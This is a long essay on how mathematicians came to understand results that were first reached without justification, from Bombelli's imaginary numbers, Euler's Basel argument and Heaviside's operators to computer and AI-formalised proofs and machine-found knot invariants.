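For *x*³ = 15*x* + 4, *q*²/4 is 4 and *p*³/27 is 125, so the formula contains the square root of −121. Yet the equation has an ordinary solution, 4, since 64 = 60 + 4. Cardano knew this, according to *Complex and Unpredictable Cardano* (2008), but he called square roots of negative numbers "sophistic" and found calculating with them a "mental torture".

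Rafael Bombelli, an engineer who drained marshes for a living, worked out how to do it in his *Algebra* of 1572. He treated √−1 as a number that obeys the usual rules of arithmetic and whose square is −1. Then

(2 + √−1)³ = 8 + 12√−1 − 6 − √−1 = 2 + 11√−1.

Since 11√−1 is √−121, the first cube root in the formula is 2 + √−1. The second is likewise 2 − √−1, and the two add up to 4. Sherry and Katz (2013) point out in *Infinitesimals, Imaginaries, Ideals, and Fictions* that substituting 4 back into the equation confirmed the answer.

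Nobody could say what √−1 was, or why it was safe to calculate with it. Bombelli had once thought the idea "more sophistic than true" (MacTutor, *Rafael Bombelli*). According to Krasnok (2026) in *From False Roots to Phasors*, Bombelli made it possible to calculate with these quantities but did not settle what they were.

His method was also less useful than the example suggests. If you don't know the cube root of 2 + √−121, you can call it *a* + *b*√−1 and try to find *a*, but the algebra leads to (2*a*)³ = 15(2*a*) + 4, which is the equation you started with. Bombelli could find the root only because 2 + √−1 is easy to guess.

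But his rules helped people see why Cardano's formula works. Call the two cube roots *u* and *v*. Multiplying out gives (*u* + *v*)³ = *u*³ + *v*³ + 3*uv*(*u* + *v*). In the example, *u*³ + *v*³ is 4 and *uv* is 5, so (*u* + *v*)³ = 4 + 15(*u* + *v*), which means *u* + *v* solves the equation. This algebra is the same whether or not *u* and *v* contain √−1. Leibniz, who had studied Bombelli's book, gave a general algebraic proof that the formula always produces a solution. He thought Bombelli hadn't realised how general the method was.

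The gap lasted about 260 years. Around 1800 Caspar Wessel and Jean-Robert Argand represented the new numbers as points in a plane, and Krasnok credits an 1831 discussion by Carl Friedrich Gauss with giving this picture wide authority. You can also define *a* + *b*√−1 as the pair (*a*, *b*), with the rule that (*a*, *b*) times (*c*, *d*) is (*ac* − *bd*, *ad* + *bc*). Any contradiction in the arithmetic of pairs would then be a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic. *Historical Changes in the Concepts of Number, Mathematics and Number Theory* (2017) credits William Rowan Hamilton with a consistent algebra of this kind. By then mathematicians were also using these numbers to explain other results, as in Avigad's second proof about sums of two squares.

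### Euler's polynomial of infinite degree

Adding the reciprocals of the squares, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, one at a time is an impractical way to find their sum, because after a million terms the total is still too small by about a millionth. Euler found another series with the same sum that needs fewer than twenty terms for similar accuracy. *Eulers Horizonte* (Aycock, 2025) describes how this gave him the value 1.644934 a few years before he knew that the sum was π²/6.

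In 1735 he presented an argument that the sum is π²/6. He started with a fact about polynomials. The polynomial (1 − *x*²/4)(1 − *x*²/9) is zero at ±2 and ±3, and its coefficient of *x*² is −(1/4 + 1/9). In general, if a polynomial has only even powers, starts with 1 and its zeros are ±*β*₁, ±*β*₂ and so on, the coefficient of *x*² is minus the sum of the 1/*β*².

Now take sin *x* divided by *x*. As an infinite series, it is 1 − *x*²/6 + *x*⁴/120 − …, and it is zero at ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on. Euler treated it as a polynomial of infinite degree. The rule then gives

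1/6 = 1/π² + 1/(4π²) + 1/(9π²) + …,

and multiplying by π² gives the answer. Since π²/6 is 1.644934…, it agreed with his earlier calculation.

Euler hadn't justified applying the rule for polynomials to infinite series, and in general it doesn't hold for them. If you multiply sin *x*/*x* by *e* to the power −*x*², which is never zero, the new function is zero at the same places. But its series begins 1 − 7*x*²/6, so the same rule would give 7π²/6 for the sum, about 11.5. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer doubted the method, though *New Proofs of the Basel Problem using Stochastic Processes* (2021) notes that Bernoulli didn't doubt the result.

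In this case the result was rigorously proved much sooner than the method was. Euler published a proof in 1743 that Aycock considers rigorous even by modern standards. It uses the series for the inverse of the sine to show that 1 + 1/9 + 1/25 + … is π²/8. The even terms, 1/4 + 1/16 + …, make up a quarter of the whole sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, so the odd terms make up three quarters and the whole sum is π²/6. Euler also found a better argument for writing the sine as an infinite product, but making it fully rigorous required a notion of convergence that Karl Weierstrass introduced in the nineteenth century. Baaz and Gamsakhurdia (2026), in *Towards a Proof-Theoretic Analysis of Incorrect/Incomplete Proofs*, therefore treat the 1735 argument as an incomplete proof that later theory repaired.

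*Interpreting the infinitesimal mathematics of Leibniz and Euler* (2016) gives a more favorable account of Euler, in which he relied on the law of continuity, as Leibniz had, rather than just guessing. But the law wasn't reliable. Aycock shows that a similar step misled Euler when he tried to solve differential equations of infinite order.

The loose argument gave people more to build on than the rigorous proof did, and they could still check each new sum numerically. The coefficient of *x*⁴ in the same series also gives the sum of the reciprocals of the fourth powers, π⁴/90, and later coefficients give the sums for sixth powers, eighth powers and so on. Euler admitted that the methods in his rigorous paper couldn't reach those sums.

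Aycock also reports Daniel Bernoulli's remark that he too would have solved the problem if he had known the exact value. The remark has some support, because his cousin Nicolaus presented a different idea for a proof in 1738. Someone who knows that the answer contains π² at least knows to look for a connection with circles.

### Heaviside's operational calculus

Oliver Heaviside, a self-taught English telegraph engineer, solved differential equations by treating differentiation as if it were a number. Suppose you connect a 1-volt battery to a coil and a resistor, in units that make both of their values 1. The current *i* plus its rate of change is then always 1. Heaviside wrote *p* for "differentiate with respect to time", so the equation became (1 + *p*)*i* = 1. Then he divided:

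*i* = 1/(1 + *p*) = 1/*p* − 1/*p*² + 1/*p*³ − …

If *p* means differentiate, 1/*p* should mean integrate. Integrating the constant 1 repeatedly from time 0 gives *t*, *t*²/2, *t*³/6 and so on, so the current is *t* − *t*²/2 + *t*³/6 − …, which is 1 − *e*⁻ᵗ. This is correct, and it describes a current that starts at zero and gradually approaches 1.

Heaviside's method gave no justification for dividing by the instruction to differentiate. It can also fail, because differentiating a function and then integrating the result from time 0 recovers the function only if it started at zero. Dead Reckonings' *Heaviside's Operator Calculus* (2007) explains that Heaviside mostly avoided this problem because his circuits started with no current.

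Heaviside's equations for long telegraph cables contained √*p*, or half a differentiation. Someone had already solved one such problem using Fourier series, so he compared the answers and concluded that √*p* applied to the constant 1 must be 1/√(π*t*). He then used this result everywhere. In *The Heaviside Operational Calculus*, Carson (1926) calls the whole approach inductive, saying that Heaviside inferred general rules from problems with known solutions and stated his most important formula without proof.

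Heaviside even used divergent series, whose running totals never approach a fixed number. In one cable problem he had two series for the same quantity. At one particular time, the convergent series begins 1 − 10 + 75 − 417, and it takes more than fifty terms to get four decimal places right. The divergent series gives 0.1278, correct to four places, after three or four terms, but it becomes useless if you keep adding terms for long enough. He stopped at the smallest term and checked his results with long numerical calculations.

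The Royal Society published two of Heaviside's papers on the method in 1893 but not the third. The mathematician William Burnside criticised the third paper's methods in nine handwritten pages (*Referee's report by William Burnside*, 1894) and advised the Society not to publish the paper. He also wanted Heaviside to remove a remark about the "Quaternian professors" in case it caused offence.

The gap lasted roughly 35 years, or longer for the divergent series. Carson showed that Heaviside's rules follow from an integral in which *p* is an ordinary number. In the example, multiplying the current 1 − *e*⁻ᵗ by *e*⁻ᵖᵗ and integrating over all positive times gives 1/(*p*(1 + *p*)), which is Heaviside's expression divided by *p*. The current is the only continuous function that gives this result for every positive *p*, so Heaviside's expression determines the current. In 1930 *Notes on the Heaviside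 Operational Calculus* described the subject as resting on a secure foundation after thirteen years of work. Carson's integral also made some problems much easier to solve. He thought Heaviside's treatment of the telegraph equation showed "almost uncanny intuition" but wasn't entirely satisfactory.

Physicists did something similar with Paul Dirac's delta function, which is zero except at a single point but has an area of 1 under it. They used it very successfully before Laurent Schwartz justified it around 1950 (Jutla and Sharma, *Why Pure Reasoning is Not Enough*, 2026).

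### Ramanujan's formulas

In January 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras, sent G. H. Hardy a letter containing about 120 mathematical statements with almost no proofs. Hardy recognised some of them and could prove others with effort. A few were unlike anything he had seen, and he decided they must be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them.

Ramanujan learned much of his mathematics from a book that listed about 5000 results, mostly without proofs, and he worked out for himself why many of them were true. So at least one person learned a great deal from unexplained results, though he was not a typical student.

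Some of Ramanujan's statements were false. He claimed to have a remarkably accurate formula for the number of primes below any given number. Hardy later explained that the formula would have been right if the zeta function had no complex zeros, which are the zeros that the Riemann hypothesis is about.

Another false statement proved useful. If you divide 1 by the series 1 − 2*x* + 2*x*⁴ − 2*x*⁹ + …, you get a series with coefficients 1, 2, 4, 8, 14, 24, 40, …. Ramanujan gave a formula for the coefficient of *xⁿ* and said that you only had to round the result to the nearest whole number. For *n* = 5 the formula gives 24.10, and the coefficient is 24. The rounded value is right for every *n* from 1 to 10, but it eventually fails. When Hardy and Ramanujan investigated why the formula was so nearly right, they found a way to estimate the number of partitions of *n*, which are the ways of writing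 *n* as a sum of positive whole numbers. Their technique, the circle method, became a standard tool in number theory.

Ramanujan's formulas lacked proofs, and often any hint of where they had come from. Mathematicians could still use individual formulas, test them numerically and look for patterns in them, but they couldn't learn his way of finding new ones. He did spend five years in England, where Hardy could ask him questions, and he published many proofs during that time.

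Proofs and explanations of some of Ramanujan's results took most of a century to arrive. He filled notebooks with more than 3000 results, largely before he left India, and the mathematician Bruce Berndt finished publishing an edition with proofs only in 1998. In his last letter to Hardy, in January 1920, Ramanujan described 17 "mock theta functions", which have almost the same symmetries as a well-known family of functions. He died three months later without giving a clear definition. In 2002 Sander Zwegers explained what these functions were by showing that adding a suitable correction to each one makes its symmetries exact.

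### The Italian geometers

From about 1885 to 1935, a group of Italian mathematicians led the study of algebraic surfaces, which are shapes defined by polynomial equations. Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi relied on a highly developed geometric intuition. By 1914 Enriques had sorted surfaces into a few broad classes. Most of this classification was right, and it is still the basis of the subject.

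The school lacked precise definitions of some basic ideas, such as how many times two curves meet at a point where they touch, or what counts as a "general" member of a family. An expert could usually tell when it was safe to ignore a special case, but as the problems became harder, even experts began to misjudge this. Enriques and Severi both published faulty proofs of one of the school's central theorems. In 1946 Severi claimed that a surface of degree six has at most 52 nodes, which are points where the surface looks like two cones touching at their tips. Fifty years later Wolf Barth found one with 65.

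Oscar Zariski, who had studied in Rome, tried to set out the Italian proofs clearly in a 1935 book and found that many had gaps. He, André Weil and others then rebuilt the foundations using algebra, and Jean-Pierre Serre and Alexander Grothendieck rebuilt them again in the 1950s and 1960s. Kunihiko Kodaira established the classification of surfaces by modern methods in the 1960s, about fifty years after Enriques had found it. The repairs took several decades, and beginners now had to learn a lot of algebra to reach results that the Italians had found by picturing curves.

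This case went worse partly because the Italians had fewer ways to check their answers. Bombelli could substitute 4 back into his equation, Euler had a numerical value to six decimal places, and Heaviside could compare a formula with known solutions. A claim about every surface of degree six is much harder to test, because there are infinitely many such surfaces and most of the ones you can easily write down have no nodes. The geometers had little except intuition to guide them, and their disagreements about whose was right could be bitter.

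### How far the comparison with AI goes

The calculus led to a great deal of understanding while it was unexplained, but this doesn't show that unexplained AI proofs probably will too. The people who used the calculus had a method they could apply to new problems, even though they couldn't properly justify it. Mathematicians began with nearly perfect justification for the Riemann hypothesis in the Lean proof, but no method they could apply to anything else.

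The difference matters because people learned so much by using these methods. Heaviside tested his rules with every circuit he solved, and by the time Carson looked for a justification, he had a long list of rules that it had to account for. Even the mistakes were informative. Mathematicians who can't adapt a proof don't get this experience, however certain they are that it is correct. These cases are good evidence that a method can advance understanding before anyone has justified it, but machine-checked proofs don't need that defence because they are already justified.

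Ramanujan's formulas are a closer match to AI solutions without explanation. He sent Hardy a letter full of results, many of them correct, without showing the reasoning behind them. Other people had to find the reasons, and for the mock theta functions they did so long after he died. That is encouraging, but his case differs from AI in several respects.

Readers of a theorem checked in Lean don't have to work out whether it is true, as Hardy did with the statements in Ramanujan's letter. The Lean file also contains a complete proof, while a formula in Ramanujan's notebooks may have nothing beside it. Someone with enough patience, or enough help from AI, can trace how any line of the file follows from the others.

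On the other hand, Ramanujan's formulas were short and usually new. A mathematician could remember one, try it on small numbers and notice that it resembled another. The Riemann hypothesis was an old conjecture, so its statement gave nobody anything new to think about, and anything new is somewhere in the Lean file. Ramanujan is therefore a better comparison for AI systems that find surprising new formulas than for ones that prove old conjectures.

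One of Ramanujan's theorems comes even closer to a certified result without an explanation. The number 4 has five partitions: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1. The number 9 has 30 partitions and 14 has 135. Ramanujan noticed that if a number ends in 4 or 9, its number of partitions is a multiple of 5, and by 1919 he had proved it. His proof manipulates infinite series but doesn't show how the partitions fall into five equal groups.

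In 1944 Freeman Dyson, then an undergraduate, suggested a way to sort the partitions into five equal groups. He subtracted the number of parts in each partition from its largest part, then grouped the partitions by the remainder when the result is divided by 5. For the five partitions of 4, the results are 3, 1, 0, −1 and −3, and the remainders are 3, 1, 0, 4 and 2, so each remainder appears exactly once. Dyson guessed that the remainders always divide the partitions equally, and Oliver Atkin and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer proved it ten years later. Their proof was complicated too, so you could still ask why the groups are equal, but people had learned something that the original proof didn't contain. Nobody doubted the theorem in 1944, and Dyson still wanted a better reason for it, which is decent evidence that certainty doesn't have to end curiosity. However, Dyson was working on a striking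 pattern that fits in one sentence, and he didn't have to read a long proof first.

The comparison with the calculus would hold again if people could extract a usable idea from a machine proof. Suppose someone reading the Riemann proof found a way of bounding a certain kind of sum, and used it on a function that isn't in the proof. They might not know why the bound holds, just as the Bernoullis didn't know why they could drop *dx*, but they could find out where it works and where it fails. They would be better off than the Bernoullis, because the idea would come with a correct proof. So the history of the calculus gives good reason to expect progress once someone has extracted such an idea, but much less reason to expect that anyone will extract one.

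Johann Bernoulli had to learn the calculus to get answers from it, but mathematicians could leave it to AI systems to extend AI proofs. If they do, even a very productive idea might add less to human understanding than the calculus did.

### The methods nobody remembers

These cases are famous mostly because they turned out well. If mathematicians had invented a hundred unjustified methods and ninety had led nowhere, books would mostly describe the other ten, and a reader could easily conclude that unjustified methods nearly always work. This survivorship bias makes the past success rate look higher than it was.

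Jutla and Sharma trace Fourier series, the delta function and several related tools, and observe that people used each one long before mathematicians had found a secure basis for it. But they only look at tools that mathematicians eventually justified, so their list can't show how often such tools turn out to be justified. They do discuss a negative case, axiomatic set theory, but they present it as mathematics that lost touch with physics, not as a tool from physics that failed.

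The waiting times have the same bias. A gap can be measured only after it has closed, and leaving out those still open makes the typical wait look too short. Mathematicians took about 260 years to justify Bombelli's numbers and about 35 to justify most of Heaviside's rules. Richard Feynman introduced path integrals in the 1940s, and physicists have used them ever since, yet seventy years later mathematicians had justified them only in special cases.

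The bias works slightly differently for checked AI proofs. Many forgotten methods presumably failed because they gave wrong answers, which a correct formal proof can't do, so the historical record may make their prospects look worse than they are. But a correct result can also go unread because nobody finds it interesting enough to explain, and historians would hardly ever notice. The Riemann hypothesis is too famous for this to happen to it, but it could easily happen to thousands of smaller theorems.

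It would be fairer to pick a collection of results in advance and see what became of all of them, including the dull ones. Berndt's edition of Ramanujan's notebooks comes nearest to this, because he went through every entry. He found that the great majority were correct, and he and others eventually proved nearly all of them. Some of the proofs, though, work by showing that two series must be identical if enough of their first coefficients agree, and then checking those coefficients. You need to know the formula before you can prove it this way, and the proof gives about as much insight as the sixteen divisions by 37. So even in this collection, which mathematicians have studied for most of a century, people can prove more of the results than they can explain.

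## Historical cases: computer proofs before modern AI

Computers have helped to prove theorems since the 1970s, so mathematicians have had time to learn from the results. Sometimes a computer checked more cases than any person could, or found the argument on its own. Sometimes people already had a proof and rewrote it so that a program could check it. For each proof, we can ask what new things it let people do, apart from citing the theorem.

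### The four colour theorem

Francis Guthrie conjectured in 1852 that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the conjecture, now called the four colour theorem, in 1976.

Suppose that some map needs five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible, so that four colours are enough for every smaller map. You can assume that no more than three countries meet at any point, because where more meet, giving two of them an extra stretch of shared border can't make the map easier to colour.

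A reducible configuration is a group of countries that this smallest map can't contain. One example is a country with three neighbours. You can leave it blank while you colour the rest of the map with four colours, then give it a colour that none of its neighbours has. A country with four neighbours is harder, because they might use all four colours, say red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. In 1879 Alfred Kempe showed how to free one of the colours. His method starts at the red neighbour and marks every country you can reach by passing only through red and green ones. If the green neighbour isn't marked, you can swap red and green in all the marked countries. The red neighbour turns green, so the blank country can be red. If the green neighbour is marked, the marked countries separate the blue neighbour from the yellow one. You can then swap blue and yellow in the same way,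 starting from the blue neighbour, and the blank country can be blue.

An unavoidable set is a list of configurations such that every map contains at least one of them. If each country, including the sea around the map, gets a score of 6 minus its number of neighbours, Euler's formula implies that the scores add up to 12. Some country therefore has a positive score, which means it has at most five neighbours. If countries with five neighbours were reducible too, the theorem would follow. Kempe thought he had shown this, but he made two colour swaps at once, and in 1890 Percy Heawood found a map where the swaps interfere with each other. Heawood used the rest of Kempe's argument to prove that five colours are enough.

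Appel and Haken replaced the country with five neighbours by a long list of larger configurations. They showed that the list was unavoidable by discharging, a method that moves the scores between nearby countries by fixed rules. The total is still 12, so some country ends up with a positive score, and they showed that one of their configurations must be near it. A computer checked that each configuration was reducible. According to Yu and Jia's *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025), the 1976 list had 1936 configurations. Appel and Haken's 1989 version had 1482, and four other mathematicians reduced the number to 633 in 1997.

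People could follow this plan, and graph theorists now use discharging to prove many other theorems. But nobody could explain why all those configurations were reducible; the only evidence was that the computer had checked them.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the theorem meant changing what "proof" means. His argument was roughly this:

1. A traditional proof is one that a mathematician can survey, going through it from beginning to end.
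2. Nobody can survey the computer's part of this proof.
3. So anyone who believes the theorem is relying partly on evidence that a machine works, which is evidence of the kind an experiment gives.

Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon. Simon's early proofs are readable, but later he announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow, and the Martians start to accept "Simon says" as a reason. Tymoczko thought accepting a computer's word was much the same.

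Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof is how we find out that we have one, not part of what makes it a proof. On this view, a computer is just another way to find out. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that ordinary proofs already contain calculations, and that trusting a person to calculate correctly also depends on experience. These replies seem right about justification, and Georges Gonthier strengthened the case for them in 2005 by completing a formal proof that also covered the computer's part. But the Martians have still learned nothing from Simon's later theorems except that they are true. If Thurston was right that the controversy was about wanting to understand, more reliable computer proofs wouldn't have ended it.

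The earlier proofs guarantee only one place in a map where you can make a reduction, either a reducible configuration or a short ring of countries that serves a similar purpose. Fifty years after the first proof, *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) proved that the number of separate such places is at least a fixed fraction of the number of countries. Its method finds reductions even in large "flat" regions, where every score is zero after discharging. Suitably large maps on other surfaces, such as a doughnut, also have flat regions, so the idea may be useful there.

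This leads to a much faster way of colouring maps. The 1997 method removes one configuration, colours the rest of the map and puts the configuration back, which takes time proportional to the square of the number of countries. The new method removes a fixed fraction of the map at once. Putting everything back is difficult because each configuration may need up to 25 successful rounds of Kempe's swaps, and a swap that helps one configuration can spoil another.

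One solution is to swap at random. In each round, you split the four colours into two pairs and toss a coin for each chain to decide whether to swap its colours. The chance that a round helps a given configuration is at least 1 in 3 × 2¹⁸, or 1 in 786,432. This bound is tiny but doesn't depend on the size of the map, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of countries. A second paper, *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time* (2026), removed the logarithm. According to that paper, its improvement came from better data structures, while the earlier one came from a new understanding of reducible configurations.

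The new proof uses 8202 configurations, far more than the 1976 proof and thirteen times as many as the 1997 one, and a computer still has to check them. Yet Inoue and colleagues can explain how common reductions are and use this to do something new, so shortening the computer's part isn't the only way to understand a proof like this better. They note, however, that every correct proof so far has needed a computer, and there is still no short explanation of why four colours are enough.

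### Boolean Pythagorean triples

Other computer proofs give people much less to follow. A small example of the kind of problem they solve is to colour the numbers from 1 to 5 red or blue so that no sum *a* + *b* = *c* is all one colour, where *a* and *b* can be equal. If 1 is red, then 2 has to be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2. So 4 is red, because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 is blue, because 1 + 3 = 4. Now 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, and it can't be blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. You can therefore colour the numbers up to 4 but not up to 5.

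The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks the same question about *a*² + *b*² = *c*². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that you can colour the numbers up to 7824 but not up to 7825. Their computer used similar reasoning but had to work through about a trillion cases. The proof is roughly 200 terabytes, and Yu and Jia write that checking it takes about two days on a modern computing cluster.

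A colouring can fail at 7825 because 7825² equals both 625² + 7800² and 5180² + 5865². If 625 and 7800 are red, and 5180 and 5865 are blue, then 7825 can't be either colour. The proof shows that every colouring of the smaller numbers leads to some conflict like this, but not why that first happens at 7825 rather than at 6000 or ten million. Nobody seems to have explained the number since, and there may be no explanation to find, as with the repeated 1828 in the digits of *e*.

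Perhaps people should ask why there is a limit at all, and whether there is one for every number of colours. The computation doesn't help with this, since it only covers two colours. In 2023 Nikos Frantzikinakis, Oleksiy Klurman and Joel Moreira made some progress by proving that if you colour the whole numbers with any finite number of colours, there are always two numbers of the same colour whose squares add up to a square. They used methods from number theory and did not draw on the 200-terabyte computer proof.

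### The Robbins conjecture

People have had more success with a machine proof that is short. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked a question about Boolean algebra, the algebra of "or" and "not". Write *x* + *y* for "*x* or *y*" and *n*(*x*) for "not *x*". The order and grouping of a sum make no difference, and

*n*(*n*(*x* + *y*) + *n*(*x* + *n*(*y*))) = *x*.

This equation means that *x* is true exactly when "*x* or *y*" and "*x* or not *y*" are both true. Robbins asked whether all the other laws of Boolean algebra, such as *n*(*n*(*x*)) = *x*, follow from these three facts. Steve Winker had shown that it would be enough to find some *c* and *d* for which adding *d* to *c* changes nothing. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP found the missing steps after searching for about eight days.

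The proof has fewer than twenty steps, and anyone can check each one, but many of the expressions have *n* inside *n* inside *n*, and it is hard to see why anyone would write them down. Bernd Dahn reworked the proof using definitions and lemmas. To understand the proof, Louis Kauffman translated it into a notation in which a box around an expression negates it.

A patient reader can now follow the whole proof, which is a gain. But following each step isn't quite the same as knowing why the theorem is true, and some substitutions still look lucky. The proof resembles Avigad's algebraic proof about sums of two squares in this respect, but for Robbins's problem nobody has yet found an equivalent of the argument with complex numbers.

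### The Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture is that no packing of equal balls fills more of space than the usual pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof reduced the problem to several thousand arrangements of balls around a central one and used a computer to show that none did better.

The journal gave the proof to twelve referees. After several years they gave up, reporting that they were "99 percent certain" it was correct, according to Nautilus' *The Elegance of a Stupid Question* (2026). Hales then led a project to produce the formal proof, which his team completed in 2014 and is about 500,000 lines long. He told Nautilus that he had been carrying all the details in his head for years, and that for the first time he was "able to let go". In his own article on Lean, Hales writes that consistency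 and reliability are what matter to him about mathematics, so the formal proof was a significant benefit to him. But it gave him justification rather than understanding, because he already understood the proof better than anyone.

But Hales did gain understanding from preparing the proof for a computer to check. To make it easier to formalise, he reorganised it around a different way of dividing up space. He then used the new version to prove another old conjecture, that if every ball in a packing touches twelve others, the balls lie in hexagonal layers. The improvement came from people rethinking the argument before the proof assistant had accepted any of it.

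Avigad gives Hales's original proof more credit. He told Nautilus that it led to new concepts, including those in Maryna Viazovska's work on packing balls in 8 and 24 dimensions. That seems generous, though the proof may well have drawn attention to such problems. Viazovska's solution in 8 dimensions uses a method that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had developed separately, and it relies on a single carefully constructed function instead of a check of thousands of arrangements. It explains much more about its own case than Hales's proof does about three dimensions, where nobody has found a function that works.

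### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked people to formalise a proof he and Dustin Clausen had written. Scholze and Clausen were trying to replace topological spaces, the standard setting for ideas such as continuity, with condensed sets. Their plan for doing calculus in this new setting depended on one difficult theorem, that certain obstructions in a new kind of vector space are always zero. Scholze wasn't entirely sure the proof was right.

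Johan Commelin, who led the formalisation, worried that he might spend two years on it only for other mathematicians to reply that they "already knew this, Peter proved it" (Quanta Magazine, 2021). The team finished checking the part that worried Scholze in June 2021 and the whole theorem in July 2022 (Lean community, *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment*, 2022).

Scholze learned more than that his proof was correct. He had found it hard to keep track of all the objects in the argument, and in 2021 he wrote that Lean had helped by always showing exactly what remained to be proved. Answering the team's questions also made him realise that the central step turned a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about whole numbers. A shape is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and convex problems are usually easier. Commelin also found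 that a simpler construction could replace one of the most complicated ingredients of the proof.

This is good evidence that formalising a proof can improve even its author's understanding. But it is Scholze's own account of one unusual project, in which people formalised the proof slowly and could ask him what he meant. Whether the theory will be widely useful is a separate question. Quanta Magazine reported in 2026 that the mathematician Ravi Vakil thinks it has made "a whole slate of mathematics" much simpler, while Scholze isn't sure how many people will use it.

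### The classification of finite simple groups

Five years after Scholze's challenge, AI agents could do this kind of work far faster. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. Under the classification, each one belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of the 26 sporadic groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the classification's original proof at about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

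People had good reason to want someone to check the proof. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete, but it had a gap that took Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith seven years to fill, as Elwes describes in *An enormous theorem*. Their work, published in 2004, was 1221 pages long.

In October 2026 Axiom's agents, directed by its staff, produced a formal proof of 43.1 million lines in 24 days. They found many problems in the published articles. Most were misprints, mistakes in tables or missing assumptions, but 34 were serious enough for Axiom to call them "noteworthy deviations".

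The most important error was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The term "unbalanced" can be illustrated with the group of rearrangements of seven cards that can be made with an even number of swaps. One of these rearrangements swaps card 1 with card 2 and card 3 with card 4. Doing it twice puts everything back, so it is called an involution. The elements that can be done before or after it with the same result form its centralizer. These include moving cards 5, 6 and 7 round in a circle. Such three-card moves, together with the element that moves nothing, form a normal subgroup of the centralizer with three elements. The full group is simple, so it has no normal subgroup with an odd number of elements apart from the trivial one. A group is unbalanced if the centralizer of some involution has a normal subgroup with an odd number of elements that doesn't come from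 a normal subgroup of the whole group with an odd number of elements. The theorem classifies such groups, as Cook explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026).

Walter's proof depended on a false assertion. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news article, the assertion was that certain operations never lead out of a particular family of groups, and the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample. Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had both worked on the original classification. The article says that people found another route, based on Solomon's work from 1976, and that Axiom's system proved the new theorem this route needed.

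Mathematicians now know that a published argument fails, where it fails and how to get round the failure, and they have a new theorem. This is more than confirmation that the classification is true. But the people who found the way round the failure could do so because they already understood the subject. To someone who wants to know why there are exactly 26 sporadic groups, the 43 million lines are probably less useful than the 350-page outline of the proof published by Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon, which Scientific American (2015) compares to CliffsNotes.

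### What a few famous cases can show

Survivorship bias affects these six cases too. Most are famous, and fame attracts people who might explain a result, so we can't tell from them how often computer proofs eventually lead to understanding.

But a few cases are enough to refute a general claim. The four colour theorem shows that people can build on a proof even if a computer has to check part of it, and the Liquid Tensor Experiment shows that formal proof can do more than catch mistakes. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem shows that a correct proof of a simple statement can go ten years without anyone explaining the result.

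None of the six cases is a long argument that a machine found by itself and people later explained, which is the kind of case that matters most for AI. People designed most of the arguments that taught them something, and the computer filled in cases or checked the details. A machine found the crucial steps of the Robbins proof, but that proof was short enough to rewrite by hand. The lack of examples isn't strong evidence that people can't explain a long machine-found argument, because there were hardly any to try to explain before 2026.

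The speed of formalisation may also affect how much people learn from it. Hales and Scholze learned from formalisation largely because it was slow and difficult, which forced people to reorganise proofs and ask each other questions. Axiom's agents took 24 days, and their most interesting new mathematics came from where they got stuck and people had to help. If AI systems get stuck less often, formalising a proof may teach people less.

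## Case reports: patterns and examples found by machine without a reason

The computer proofs of the last fifty years all contained an argument, even if nobody could read it. A machine can also produce something without an argument, such as a pattern in a table of numbers or an object that turns out to have an unusual property when checked. The whole explanation is then still missing, and in four recent cases people made very different amounts of progress towards finding one.

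### The signature of a knot

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, and two loops are the same knot if you can move one into the shape of the other without cutting it. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same however you move the loop. One invariant is the signature, a whole number calculated from a surface whose edge is the knot. Others come from measuring lengths and volumes in the space around the knot, which for most knots has a natural curved geometry called hyperbolic. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021) notes that earlier work didn't seem to connect the signature with these geometric invariants.

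András Juhász and Marc Lackenby worked with researchers at DeepMind to look for a connection between a knot's signature and its geometric invariants. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from about a dozen of these invariants. It predicted well, which suggested that there was a connection but didn't show what it was. They then measured how sensitive the predictions were to small changes in each input, and found that three inputs mattered much more than the rest. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), they trained a second network on those three alone and confirmed that the three held nearly all the information about the signature.

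All three inputs describe the cusp, the region close to the knot. In hyperbolic geometry, the surface of a thin tube around the knot is flat, like a sheet of paper with opposite edges glued together. A path can start on a loop that goes around the tube the short way, leave it at right angles and continue straight until it meets the loop again. The path goes once along the knot and usually also some way around the tube. The natural slope is the number of times the path goes around the tube, which needn't be a whole number. It equals the real part of *λ*/*μ*, where the complex numbers *λ* and *μ* represent the long and short loops.

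When the researchers plotted the signature *σ* against the slope, the points lay close to a line, with the signature about half the slope. Their first guess was that there are constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

|2*σ* − slope| < *c*₁ × volume + *c*₂.

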